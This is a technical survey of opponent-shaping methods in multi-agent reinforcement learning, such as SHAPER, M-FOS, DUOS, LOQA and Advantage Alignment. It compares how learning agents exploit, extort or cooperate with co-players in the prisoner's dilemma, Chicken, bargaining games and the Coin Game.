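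One test of context used a naive co-player that stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. The best response was then to stop teaching it and exploit whatever policy it had reached. SHAPER detected the change and averaged −0.8 per round, against −1.25 for a version without context. In matching pennies with only two rounds per episode, SHAPER averaged 0.5, while a version that kept no memory between episodes averaged 0. With 100 rounds per episode, that version also reached 0.5, because it had enough rounds to infer the co-player's current policy from play.

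Khan and colleagues then compared the methods by pairing each with a naive learner in three versions of the dilemma. Each entry gives the agent's reward first and the naive learner's second, per round in the matrix game and per episode in the other two. In the last row, both players are naive learners.

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
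| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| The Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the matrix game, the agents with more memory earned more, and their co-players earned less. The Good Shepherd's fixed policy produced something close to mutual cooperation. SHAPER came close to the most one-sided result possible, in which the learner always cooperates and SHAPER always defects.

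### Larger games and more players

Planning over a co-player's learning takes more experience as games grow. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) derives a bound on the experience needed by R-FOS, a simplified version of M-FOS that divides the possible policies into a finite grid. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the original game, and experiments in matching pennies showed the same pattern.

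SHAPER nevertheless worked in a more complicated game, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. Two players with a limited view walk around a grid and collect tokens marked "cooperate" or "defect". When one hits the other with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each player's chance of cooperating is the share of its tokens marked "cooperate".

In this game, SHAPER and its co-player each earned about four times as much as a naive learner did with another naive learner. Their rewards were almost equal, even though SHAPER had exploited naive learners more severely than the other methods did in the matrix game. M-FOS and The Good Shepherd also raised both players' rewards, but the naive learner earned more than they did.

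During the first 20 episodes, SHAPER picked up almost every token on the grid, especially the "defect" tokens, so its co-player could collect little except "cooperate" tokens. The co-player earned some reward while holding these and learned to prefer them. SHAPER's early influence therefore came from controlling what its co-player could do, whereas LOLA agents learned reciprocity.

The Coin Game was a poor test of these abilities. The Good Shepherd scored about as well as SHAPER without using memory, although in principle a player needs memory to tell whether the other has been cooperating. Khan and colleagues found that the current board often reveals what the players did earlier. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for instance, the players have almost certainly just raced for a coin, which means one of them was defecting. They also found that a trained agent could collect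 coins so quickly that a naive learner had little chance to learn, and they changed the learner's view of the board to correct this. Earlier high scores against naive learners in the Coin Game may partly reflect this advantage.

Khan and colleagues also paired shapers with each other in the Matrix game after training them only against naive learners, and their skill carried over to only some pairings. Two copies of SHAPER earned 16.48 each and two copies of M-FOS earned 16.25 each, about three times what naive pairs earned. SHAPER and The Good Shepherd did best, earning 28.61 and 20.23 respectively. But SHAPER and M-FOS did poorly together, earning 7.32 and 5.08 respectively, and two copies of The Good Shepherd earned nothing.

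With more than two players, the number of shapers also matters. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) ran SHAPER in games with three to five players. One shaper among naive learners usually raised total welfare, but the benefit shrank as the group grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers formed a majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that total welfare fell. Training selected whole groups of shapers by their success, which gave the shapers in a group a common interest but no reason to spare the naive learners.

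### DUOS: learning a rule for learning

M-FOS and SHAPER store what they learn about shaping in the same system that selects their actions. In 2026 Lee and colleagues separated the two in DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). Training produces a learning rule, which then stays fixed. In each new encounter, the rule starts with a random policy and improves it from experience.

After each match of 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the rule receives four statistics for each of the five situations that a memory-one policy distinguishes: how often the situation arose, how often the co-player cooperated in it, how likely DUOS was to cooperate and what DUOS earned on average. It also uses DUOS's own payoff table and information from earlier matches. It then raises or lowers the log-odds of cooperating in each situation by at most 1, where an increase of 1 turns a 50% chance of cooperating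 into 73%. A small policy network is then adjusted to fit the new values. DUOS has no access to the co-player's policy, payoffs or learning rule in these encounters.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule on lifetimes of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training weight went to copies of DUOS, 40% to naive learners, 10% to players that almost always cooperate, and 10% to players that almost always defect. The program added random noise to the rule's changes and ran four lifetimes from the same starting policies. It made a noisy change more likely if the change led to more reward later in its lifetime than the other three lifetimes did. This avoids differentiating through any player's learning, although the program used both players' policies to calculate the rewards exactly.

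When DUOS played a naive learner, both started out cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Mutual cooperation paid each player 3 and mutual defection paid each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. DUOS averaged 3.96 over the lifetime and the learner averaged 0.90. As with M-FOS, the learner would have done better by defecting in every round.

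A control experiment shows that DUOS got this result by changing its policy over time. Lee and colleagues replayed the same lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's reward in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. The final policy could exploit a learner that already cooperated, but it could not have taught the learner to cooperate.

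Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Versions from different training runs also cooperated with each other. But Lee and colleagues helped DUOS learn to cooperate with its equals by crediting both copies with the average of their payoffs whenever two played each other in training. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a capable shaper can exploit naive players and still cooperate with its equals.

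This averaging removes the social dilemma. If both copies defect, each gets a credit of 1. If only one cooperates, each gets 2.5, the average of 0 and 5, and if both cooperate, each gets 3. Cooperating therefore raises a copy's credit even in a single round, whatever the other copy does. Lee and colleagues call the goal of a variant trained entirely this way a "common-interest objective". They point out that in a symmetric game, pursuing this objective improves a single copy's expected payoff when both copies use the same rule. But training with averaged credit doesn't test whether one player could gain by changing its rule while the other kept the old one, which a self-interested designer would also want to know.

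M-FOS's cooperation in self-play is better evidence on this question because its two agents started from different networks and each learned from its own reward. However, they needed the schedule of naive partners and could read each other's policies, which DUOS cannot do.

Lee and colleagues looked for players that could exploit DUOS. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter that saw DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then trained the rule further against a mixture that included the exploiters. In matching pennies, this reduced how much a new exploiter could gain, from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, they measured how much more an exploiter earned than tit-for-tat would have earned against the same rule. This difference was already small, at 0.106, and fell to 0.078, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

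DUOS also won the nine-method prisoner's dilemma tournament in which LOLA came second, averaging 2.18 points per round against LOLA's 1.96. It earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, but the ranking depended only on total score, as in Axelrod's tournaments. Without the matches against the naive learner, DUOS would still have finished ahead of LOLA, by 1.93 to 1.83, so its lead did not depend entirely on exploiting that learner.

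Across five games, DUOS ranked first among the four methods tested in all of them, followed by SHAPER, M-FOS and the naive learner. It came second in matching pennies and third in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, its rule could only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step, and training left that step almost unchanged, so DUOS learned much like an ordinary agent and did not shape its co-player.

The prisoner's dilemma results also show how the far-sighted methods fared against one another. Each entry is the average reward of the method on the left, and a dash marks a pairing outside the tournament:

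| | Against a naive learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | — | 1.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | — | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.35 | — | 2.13 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.93 |

All three took most of the gains against the naive learner, though Lee and colleagues' version of SHAPER fell slightly short of the reward they required in their check against the original. When paired with each other, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, earned little more than they would have from mutual defection. Each did better against DUOS, but no pairing of two different methods in the table came near the 3 points per player that full cooperation would have earned.

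## 2021–2026: games in which cooperative agents disagree about the terms

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one obvious cooperative outcome, which makes it an easy case in one respect. If both players always cooperate, they reach the highest possible total and share it equally. Two companies could train agents without any contact, and each could still guess what the other's agent would count as cooperation. Many other games offer several ways to cooperate, each favouring a different player. In those games, an agent that has learned to reciprocate still has to determine what to demand in return.

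Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, defined a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Their simplest example is a repeated choice between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, with player 1's payoff listed first:

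| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the payoffs were symmetric, say 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, tossing a coin that both players can see would satisfy any impartial standard. With the payoffs in the table, reasonable standards conflict. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 rather than 4, but Stravinsky gives the higher minimum, 2 rather than 1. Under a standard John Nash proposed in 1950, the best option is the one with the highest product of the players' gains. That is the coin toss, whose expected gains of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

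### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA and an extension of a tit-for-tat method that Lerer and Peysakhovich had developed for complex games. The tit-for-tat method trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise a measure that the designer chooses, and a punishment policy that the agent uses when its co-player departs from the cooperative one. Some of these agents maximised the players' total reward, and others also penalised inequality. All of them knew each other's rewards.

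In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when paired. In the concert game and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, separately trained agents that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. LOLA has no explicit standard, but different training runs of the concert game settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

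In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent can mistake cooperation by a different standard for defection. The players can collect one kind of coin only by reaching it together. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Another kind of coin belongs to a single player, who can collect it alone. An agent that dislikes inequality will let the worse-off player take some of these individual coins, whereas an agent that maximises the total may punish that player for taking them.

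On a scale from 0 (failure) to 1 (the best result by either standard), a pair scored 0.12 when player 1 maximised the total and player 2 disliked inequality. The pair scored 0.92 with the standards swapped, probably because player 1 was now willing to concede extra coins that player 2 did not try to take.

### How two reciprocators can punish each other forever

The concert table shows why such a conflict need not end. Suppose player 1 expects both to choose Bach and player 2 expects both to choose Stravinsky. Each player follows its own standard until the other departs from that standard, and from then on holds the other to the lowest payoff it can impose.

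In the first round they choose different concerts and get 0 each, so each has seen the other break the rule. Player 1's harshest punishment is to choose Bach, which limits player 2 to 1 instead of 2. Player 2's harshest punishment is to choose Stravinsky, which limits player 1 to 2 instead of 4. Both therefore repeat their first move and get 0 in every later round. Because each player punishes by repeating its original demand, neither can tell whether the other is punishing or insisting. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players would do no better, because they would swap concerts every round and never meet.

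Stastny and colleagues proved that lasting mutual punishment of this kind can occur in a broad class of repeated bargaining games, even though each agent's policy belongs to an efficient equilibrium. Their trained agents failed in the concert game without punishing each other. The tit-for-tat method did not count a different choice of concert as defection, so each agent kept choosing the concert it preferred.

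Milder punishment can help only to a limited extent. If meeting at Stravinsky is an equilibrium, player 1 cannot average more than 2 by insisting on Bach, and if meeting at Bach is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot average more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. Both limits apply when each player brings the policy from its own favourite equilibrium, so the players miss each other in at least a third of rounds.

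### Agents that accept several standards

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed an agent with a set of acceptable standards. If the co-player's behaviour fits another standard in the set, the agent picks a standard again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when player 2 was such an agent, and to 0.91 when player 1 was instead. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common.

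But a flexible agent is open to exploitation, because it ends up following the standard of any co-player that accepts only one. Suppose each designer can choose a flexible agent or a stubborn one that insists on the designer's favourite concert. Ignoring the few rounds that flexible agents need to find a match, the average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
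| **Player 1 stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does best with a stubborn agent if the other designer's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. The designers now face their own bargaining problem, which has the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

### Chicken

In the version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, so they crashed about 86% of the time.

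After a single update, a LOLA agent usually drove straight with high probability, which pushed its co-player to learn to swerve. This worked almost perfectly against a naive learner, with LOLA earning 0.94 and the learner −0.97. When two LOLA agents played each other, each tried to force the other to swerve.

M-FOS looks much further ahead than LOLA, but it gave way to LOLA and averaged −0.94 while LOLA averaged 0.87. M-FOS had to start from a random policy, while LOLA was driving straight almost immediately. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. The outcome depended on which agent could commit first. Two M-FOS agents playing each other averaged −0.01, but they had trained on the schedule that gradually replaced naive partners with each other.

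Whether LOLA agents crash also depends on how they calculate their updates. In experiments by Willi and colleagues, the LOLA agents that crashed used the original linear approximation, while agents using an exact version swerved at high look-ahead rates. But the approximation may not explain the crashes that Lu and colleagues found, because the formula they give for LOLA does not include it.

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, treated the choice of learning method as a game between the people who deploy the agents. The agents played single-round games in which they could predict each other's choices, and they learned after every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a look-ahead rate of 3 was close to the best choice against every rival, so designers had no reason to keep raising the rate. Two LOLA agents with this rate earned almost the full 30 points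 for mutual cooperation.

In Chicken, a rate of 3 was again the best choice, but the gain came at the co-player's expense. Each driver got 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that driver got 0 and the other got 40. LOLA with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against LOLA with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. Two agents with a rate of 3 averaged only 21.2. Two naive learners average 20, because one learns to always swerve and gets 0, while the other learns to never swerve and gets 40.

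Hutter also paired LOLA with SOS in the tandem game. LOLA did better than SOS against either opponent, but two LOLA agents did worse than two SOS agents. Choosing a learning method was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interested designers would both choose LOLA.

### When the problem is trust

Lee and colleagues ran their 2026 tournament in Chicken and Stag Hunt. In their version of Chicken, the drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. In Stag Hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other, who hunts hare, gets 3. Both players in Stag Hunt prefer the same outcome, so they have no terms to settle, and each only needs to be confident enough that the other will also hunt stag.

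DUOS played both games with the learning rule it had acquired in the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS and SHAPER had trained on each game against naive learners. The table gives average rewards per round in the order in which the players are named:

| Players | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 0.11, 0.30 | 3.71, 3.57 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 0.07, 0.27 | 3.46, 3.34 |
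| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.91, 0.98 | 3.93, 3.94 |
| SHAPER and a naive learner | 3.92, 0.98 | 3.82, 3.85 |
| Two copies of DUOS | 2.92 each | 3.79 each |

In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER drove straight and DUOS did not yield to them, so these pairs mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had mainly learned to exploit, because they had trained only with naive learners. The naive learner came second of the seven methods, though it had come eighth of nine in the prisoner's dilemma. Its average in Chicken was 1.53, compared with 1.52 for DUOS, 1.49 for LOLA, 1.35 for SHAPER and 1.34 for M-FOS.

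A version of DUOS that trained on Chicken did learn to yield. In a tournament without SHAPER, it earned 0.98 per round against M-FOS instead of 0.11, but M-FOS then earned 3.87. Its average over all opponents rose from 1.81 to 2.11, yet it fell from first place to third because some of its rivals gained more. It was also much easier to exploit. An exploiter earned 0.89 more per round against it than tit-for-tat did, compared with 0.02 more against the version that would not yield. Stastny and colleagues had described this drawback of flexibility.

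When each method played copies of itself, SHAPER and M-FOS had the two highest scores in Stag Hunt and the two lowest in Chicken. Naive learners did poorly with each other in Stag Hunt, but a naive learner paired with M-FOS earned 3.94, almost the maximum. DUOS came only fifth in the Stag Hunt tournament, largely because its rule came from another game. A version trained on Stag Hunt scored 0.25 more per round.

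### Influence and agreement

Influencing a co-player and agreeing with it about what each side should get are different abilities. The difference is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that can induce cooperation has little doubt about which outcome to aim for. The training in these experiments mostly improved the first ability. M-FOS and SHAPER could make a naive learner swerve almost every time, but they had no shared rule for deciding which of them should swerve when they played each other.

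A better learning method does not by itself provide such a rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the choice between standards for dividing gains "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". A stronger optimiser can get closer to the best outcome by a given standard, but two strong optimisers with different standards will pursue different outcomes.

Foresight can still change the terms players reach. In the ultimatum game, Hutter found that a LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate can learn to refuse an unequal offer. Refusing can give the responder more bargaining power and so a better deal, even if the two sides don't share a standard.

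Agents that can negotiate might do better. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test of cooperation between language models based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a proof that a small version of its game has two efficient equilibria, which differ in who gets a disputed province. It treats the ability to negotiate which one to play as part of cooperating well. But communication would not remove the trade-off that Stastny and colleagues identified, because a policy that reaches efficient outcomes with co-players who hold different standards still gives those co-players a reason to demand more.

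## 2023–2026: cheaper shaping through estimates of the co-player's values

LOLA, POLA and M-FOS take a lot of computation to train when policies are large neural networks. In 2023 and 2024, overlapping groups of researchers at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute, developed methods that need less. Most of these methods train the agent to change what the co-player's actions are worth to it, on the assumption that the co-player tends to choose the actions worth most to it. They do this without predicting how the co-player's parameters will change.

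The action value Q₂(s, b) is the discounted reward that player 2 can expect if it takes action *b* in situation *s* and follows its usual policy afterwards. This value also depends on player 1's policy, so if player 1 begins to retaliate against defection, defecting becomes worth less to player 2. The advantage of a round's moves is how much they raise or lower the discounted reward a player expects. If a player expected −1.5 from a round and got −1, and its later prospects are unchanged, the advantage is +0.5.

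### Estimating the value of a pair of policies

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, estimated the value of whole policies instead of single actions. They defined the meta-value W₁ as player 1's reward under the current policies plus its discounted rewards as both players go on learning:

W₁(θ₁, θ₂) = V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + κ · W₁(θ₁′, θ₂′)

Here θ₁′ and θ₂′ are the policies after the next learning step, and κ sets how much later steps count. The agent follows the gradient of its own meta-value:

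θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁W₁

Unlike a LOLA agent, a Meta-Value Learning agent takes many learning steps into account, including its own. When two such agents meet, each correctly assumes that the other uses the same rule. Because the first equation defines W₁ in terms of itself, Meta-Value Learning trains a neural network to make the equation's two sides agree.

The longer horizon helped in a small coordination game with two stable outcomes, one of which both players preferred but neither could reach alone. Naive learners ended at whichever outcome was nearer their starting point, and LOLA did only slightly better. With κ above 0.9, Meta-Value Learning reached the better outcome from every starting point tested.

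In the prisoner's dilemma, the average rewards per round were:

| Co-player | Meta-Value Learning | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.55 | −2.00 |
| LOLA | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Copy of itself | −1.05 | −1.05 |

The agent extorted the naive learner, which earned no more than it would have from mutual defection. Against LOLA, the agent did slightly worse than its opponent despite being more far-sighted. Copies of the agent cooperated with each other although each pursued its own reward, but they shared one network for estimating values.

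The method needs access to the co-player's parameters because its value network takes both players' parameters as input. Cooijmans and colleagues used policies with only five parameters and said the method's main weakness was the difficulty of scaling it to neural network policies.

### Training against a best response

M-FOS had exploited LOLA by planning further ahead. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in POLA. They had a POLA agent play the Coin Game against a tree-search player, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move. The tree-search player earned more by sometimes taking the POLA agent's coins than it would have by always cooperating.

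Best Response Shaping therefore assumes that the co-player will find the best reply to the agent's policy. A neural network called the detective plays this part in training. It learns to maximise its own reward against current and earlier versions of the agent. Before each move, it simulates short continuations between the agent and a random player to estimate how the agent would respond. The detective's moves thus depend on the agent's policy π₁, and the agent can differentiate through them. Its update is its total reward from the game multiplied by

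Σₜ ∇₁ [log π₁(aₜ) + log π₂(bₜ | π₁)]

The first part is ordinary policy-gradient learning. The second makes the detective more likely to repeat the moves it made in games that went well for the agent.

A best responder accepts any terms that beat its alternatives, so this objective encourages extortion. Agents trained on it alone in a six-round prisoner's dilemma defected first and then copied the co-player, so two copies never cooperated. Agents trained with exact gradients learned an extortionate policy like Press and Dyson's. In the Coin Game, agents exploited constant cooperators and did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

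To prevent this, Aghajohari and colleagues added self-play in which one policy controls both players and learns from the effects of both players' moves. They proved that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to rewarding both players with their combined score. With this addition, the agents learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated almost fully with copies of themselves, and the tree-search player always cooperated with the agents. Training against the detective gave a selfish co-player a reason to cooperate, but the agents needed a shared reward to cooperate with each other.

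### LOQA

*LOQA*, or Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), replaces the detective with the assumption that the co-player chooses each action *b* with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)). The co-player then usually takes the action it values most but sometimes takes another.

In a two-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and γ = 0.96, player 2 loses one point by cooperating rather than defecting in the first round. If player 1 ignores that move, LOQA's assumption implies that player 2 cooperates 27% of the time. If player 1 copies the move in the second round, player 2's cooperation also earns two points in that round, or 1.92 after discounting. Cooperating is then worth 0.92 more than defecting, and player 2 cooperates 72% of the time.

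LOQA's update has the same form as Best Response Shaping's, with the assumed policy π̂₂ in place of the detective:

Σₜ A₁(t) · ∇₁ [log π₁(aₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ)]

If a round went well for player 1, the second part changes player 1's policy so that player 2's move in that round becomes more valuable to player 2. Player 1 can estimate this change from games it has already played, without simulating any learning steps.

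The table shows average rewards per move in the three-by-three Coin Game. The LOQA figures come from a separate set of experiments, in which full cooperation earned 0.35.

| Agent | Against a copy | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |

LOQA trained in two hours on one processor, while POLA took eight. LOQA also worked on larger grids, where an agent needs more moves to retaliate. On grids up to six by six, every LOQA run met a strict standard for both cooperating with copies of itself and resisting a constant defector. No POLA or M-FOS run met that standard on any grid larger than three by three.

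The LOQA agents trained against themselves and their earlier versions. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed self-play, the agents cooperated somewhat less with each other but performed almost as well overall, so LOQA depends less on self-play than Best Response Shaping does. The published method assumes access to the co-player's real action values, although the agent's own estimates could replace them.

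LOQA also showed a familiar weakness of tit-for-tat. After some time in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated throughout nearly every game. They then had little experience of defection and became less likely to retaliate.

### Deriving Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces LOQA's shaping term to a product of the two players' advantages. The paper assumes that player 2 chooses *b* with probability proportional to exp(β · Q₂(s, b)), where β measures how strongly player 2's choices follow its values.

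Start with LOQA's shaping term for one round, *k*, discounted to the start of the game: γᵏ · A₁(k) · ∇₁ log π̂₂(bₖ). The logarithm of the probability is β · Q₂ minus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ignoring that last term gives

βγᵏ · A₁(k) · ∇₁Q₂(sₖ, bₖ)

Player 2's action value consists of its reward in round *k* and its discounted value from the next round onwards. Duque and colleagues kept only player 1's influence on the later rounds. By the usual policy-gradient formula, this influence is the sum, over all rounds *t* after *k*, of

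γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A₂(t) · ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ)

In other words, player 1 makes player 2's earlier move more valuable by becoming more likely to do things later that benefit player 2. The last step collects everything that affects player 1's move in round *t*. Each earlier round contributes player 1's advantage in that round multiplied by player 2's advantage now. The result is ordinary policy-gradient learning with a modified advantage:

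A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S₁(t) · A₂(t)

S₁(t) is the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A₁(k) over all rounds *k* before *t*, so recent rounds count most. However, if we trace the discount factors through the steps above, every past round gets equal weight. In their program, Duque and colleagues used an equally weighted sum divided by 1 + *t*, which they found worked better.

The signs of S₁ and A₂ determine what the extra term does:

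| Player 1's past advantages | Effect of player 1's move on player 2 | The extra term makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Helps | More likely |
| Positive | Hurts | Less likely |
| Negative | Helps | Less likely |
| Negative | Hurts | More likely |

Suppose both players in the two-round game begin by choosing their actions with coin tosses. Player 1's advantage in the first round averages +1 if player 2 cooperates and −1 if it defects. In the second round, player 1 loses one point by cooperating and player 2 gains two. The modified advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore −1 + 1.84β after player 2 has cooperated and −1 − 1.84β after it has defected. With β = 1, these are +0.84 and −2.84, so player 1 learns tit-for-tat. If β is below about 0.54, player 1 learns to defect in both cases. Like LOLA's look-ahead rate, β determines whether the expected influence on player 2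 outweighs the point lost by cooperating.

Training requires the co-player's advantages, which the program estimates with a second value network trained on the co-player's rewards. Once trained, the policy can act without these estimates.

### From coins to negotiation and shared harvests

In the prisoner's dilemma, ten runs of Advantage Alignment consistently produced something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents did about as well as LOQA agents. The Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect could not exploit them.

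Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which two agents bid between 0 and 5 for each item. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. An agent's reward is its bid times the item's value to it, divided by either 5 or the sum of the two bids, whichever is larger. By this formula, agents that cooperate by bidding 5 for items they value highly and 1 for the rest average 2.17 points per item. If both bid 5 for everything, they average 1.5. But an agent that bids 5 for everything against a cooperative bidder averages 2.33 and leaves the other with 1.33, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

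Ordinary learners bid high for everything. Learners rewarded with the combined score cooperated with each other, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted agents that always bid high. The researchers made the item values public because the method's access to the co-player's value function would otherwise have given it an unfair edge. Training was unstable, so they selected the version that earned the most.

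The largest test was Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent tests. Seven agents, each seeing only the nearby area, collect apples from six bushes. An apple grows back only if others remain close by, so greedy picking can permanently destroy a bush. For evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two exploitative agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an exploitative baseline scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the next-best method averaged 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs.

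The behaviour behind this score was partly territorial. With β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, the setting that gave the best score, agents guarded their own bushes, zapped intruders and picked with moderate restraint. With β = 2, they left some apples on every bush and earned the highest collective reward when playing with each other, but greedy agents exploited them.

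With more than two players, the formula multiplies an agent's past advantages by the sum of the other agents' present advantages. An agent that has done badly therefore learns to hurt the group, regardless of who caused its losses. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applied this version to a climate-investment game, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapted the method to language models.

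### Whether the reciprocity is built in

The formula makes agents help after good treatment and hurt after bad, but its derivation starts from player 1's own reward. Player 2's advantage enters only because player 2's choices depend on its values. This gives a reply to the objection that the agents reciprocate because their designers wrote reciprocity into the update. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOQA's shaping term is the same apart from a scaling factor. Under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages, with the rounds paired differently.

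Advantage Alignment also differs from altruism in how it treats mutual defection. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Two agents that always defect would therefore have no reason to stop, whereas agents rewarded with their combined score would have one, because cooperating raises the total.

In the two-round game, player 1 gains nothing by returning cooperation in the last round unless the prospect of it changes player 2's first move. If player 2 chooses as assumed, with β = 1, player 1's promise to copy its move raises the chance that player 2 cooperates in the first round from 27% to 72%. Player 1 gains 0.89 points from this increase and loses 0.69 by keeping the promise. Against a player that tosses a coin in the first round, player 1 loses 0.48 points by following the same policy and gains nothing.

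The update assumes that every co-player responds to incentives, without checking whether it does. In the Coin Game, agents cooperated with constant cooperators, whose coins they could have taken without retaliation. The researchers also chose β separately for each game, from 0.25 in the Coin Game to 3 in negotiation, though part of this difference may reflect the scale of the rewards. The agents' reciprocity thus follows from self-interest combined with this fixed assumption. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had no such assumption built in, mostly learned to exploit naive learners.

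### Reciprocity in the reward or the value

The Reciprocator, introduced by Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, makes reciprocity part of the agent's reward. The agent keeps a balance of how much the co-player's actions have raised or lowered its own expected return. In each round it receives a bonus equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its action on the co-player's expected return. This bonus closely resembles the extra term in Advantage Alignment, but the Reciprocator is rewarded for repaying a favour whether or not the co-player will respond.

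In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournaments, the Reciprocator came first in Chicken, last in Stag Hunt and seventh of nine in the prisoner's dilemma, where it averaged 1.08 points against a naive learner, which got 1.93. It had considerable help, since it received the co-player's policy and payoffs and played 2,048 practice matches before each update.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, changed the agent's action values instead. Their agent never sees the co-player's reward. It predicts the co-player's response *b̂* to its own action *a*, then uses its own value function with the roles reversed to estimate what the co-player would get:

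Q₁(s, a, b) + α · Q₁(s, b̂, a)

Maximising this sum trains a cooperative policy, and replacing the plus sign with a minus trains a hostile one. A switching rule modelled on tit-for-tat chooses between them according to how cooperative the co-player has been.

The method is described as working without shared or modified rewards, but adding an estimate of the co-player's value still changes what the agent maximises. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if the predicted response doesn't depend on the agent's move, cooperating changes the sum by −1 + 2α. An agent with α above one half therefore cooperates even with a co-player it expects to defect, as an altruist would. The switching rule protects the agent from exploitation.

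Morri and colleagues found that agents using the cooperative policy learned to cooperate faster than agents trained on shared rewards. A single agent with the switching rule could also get an ordinary learner to cooperate, even while both were still learning. The cooperation comes mostly from the altered values and the hand-designed switch. The method covers only two-player games, where it is clear whom to punish for a defection.

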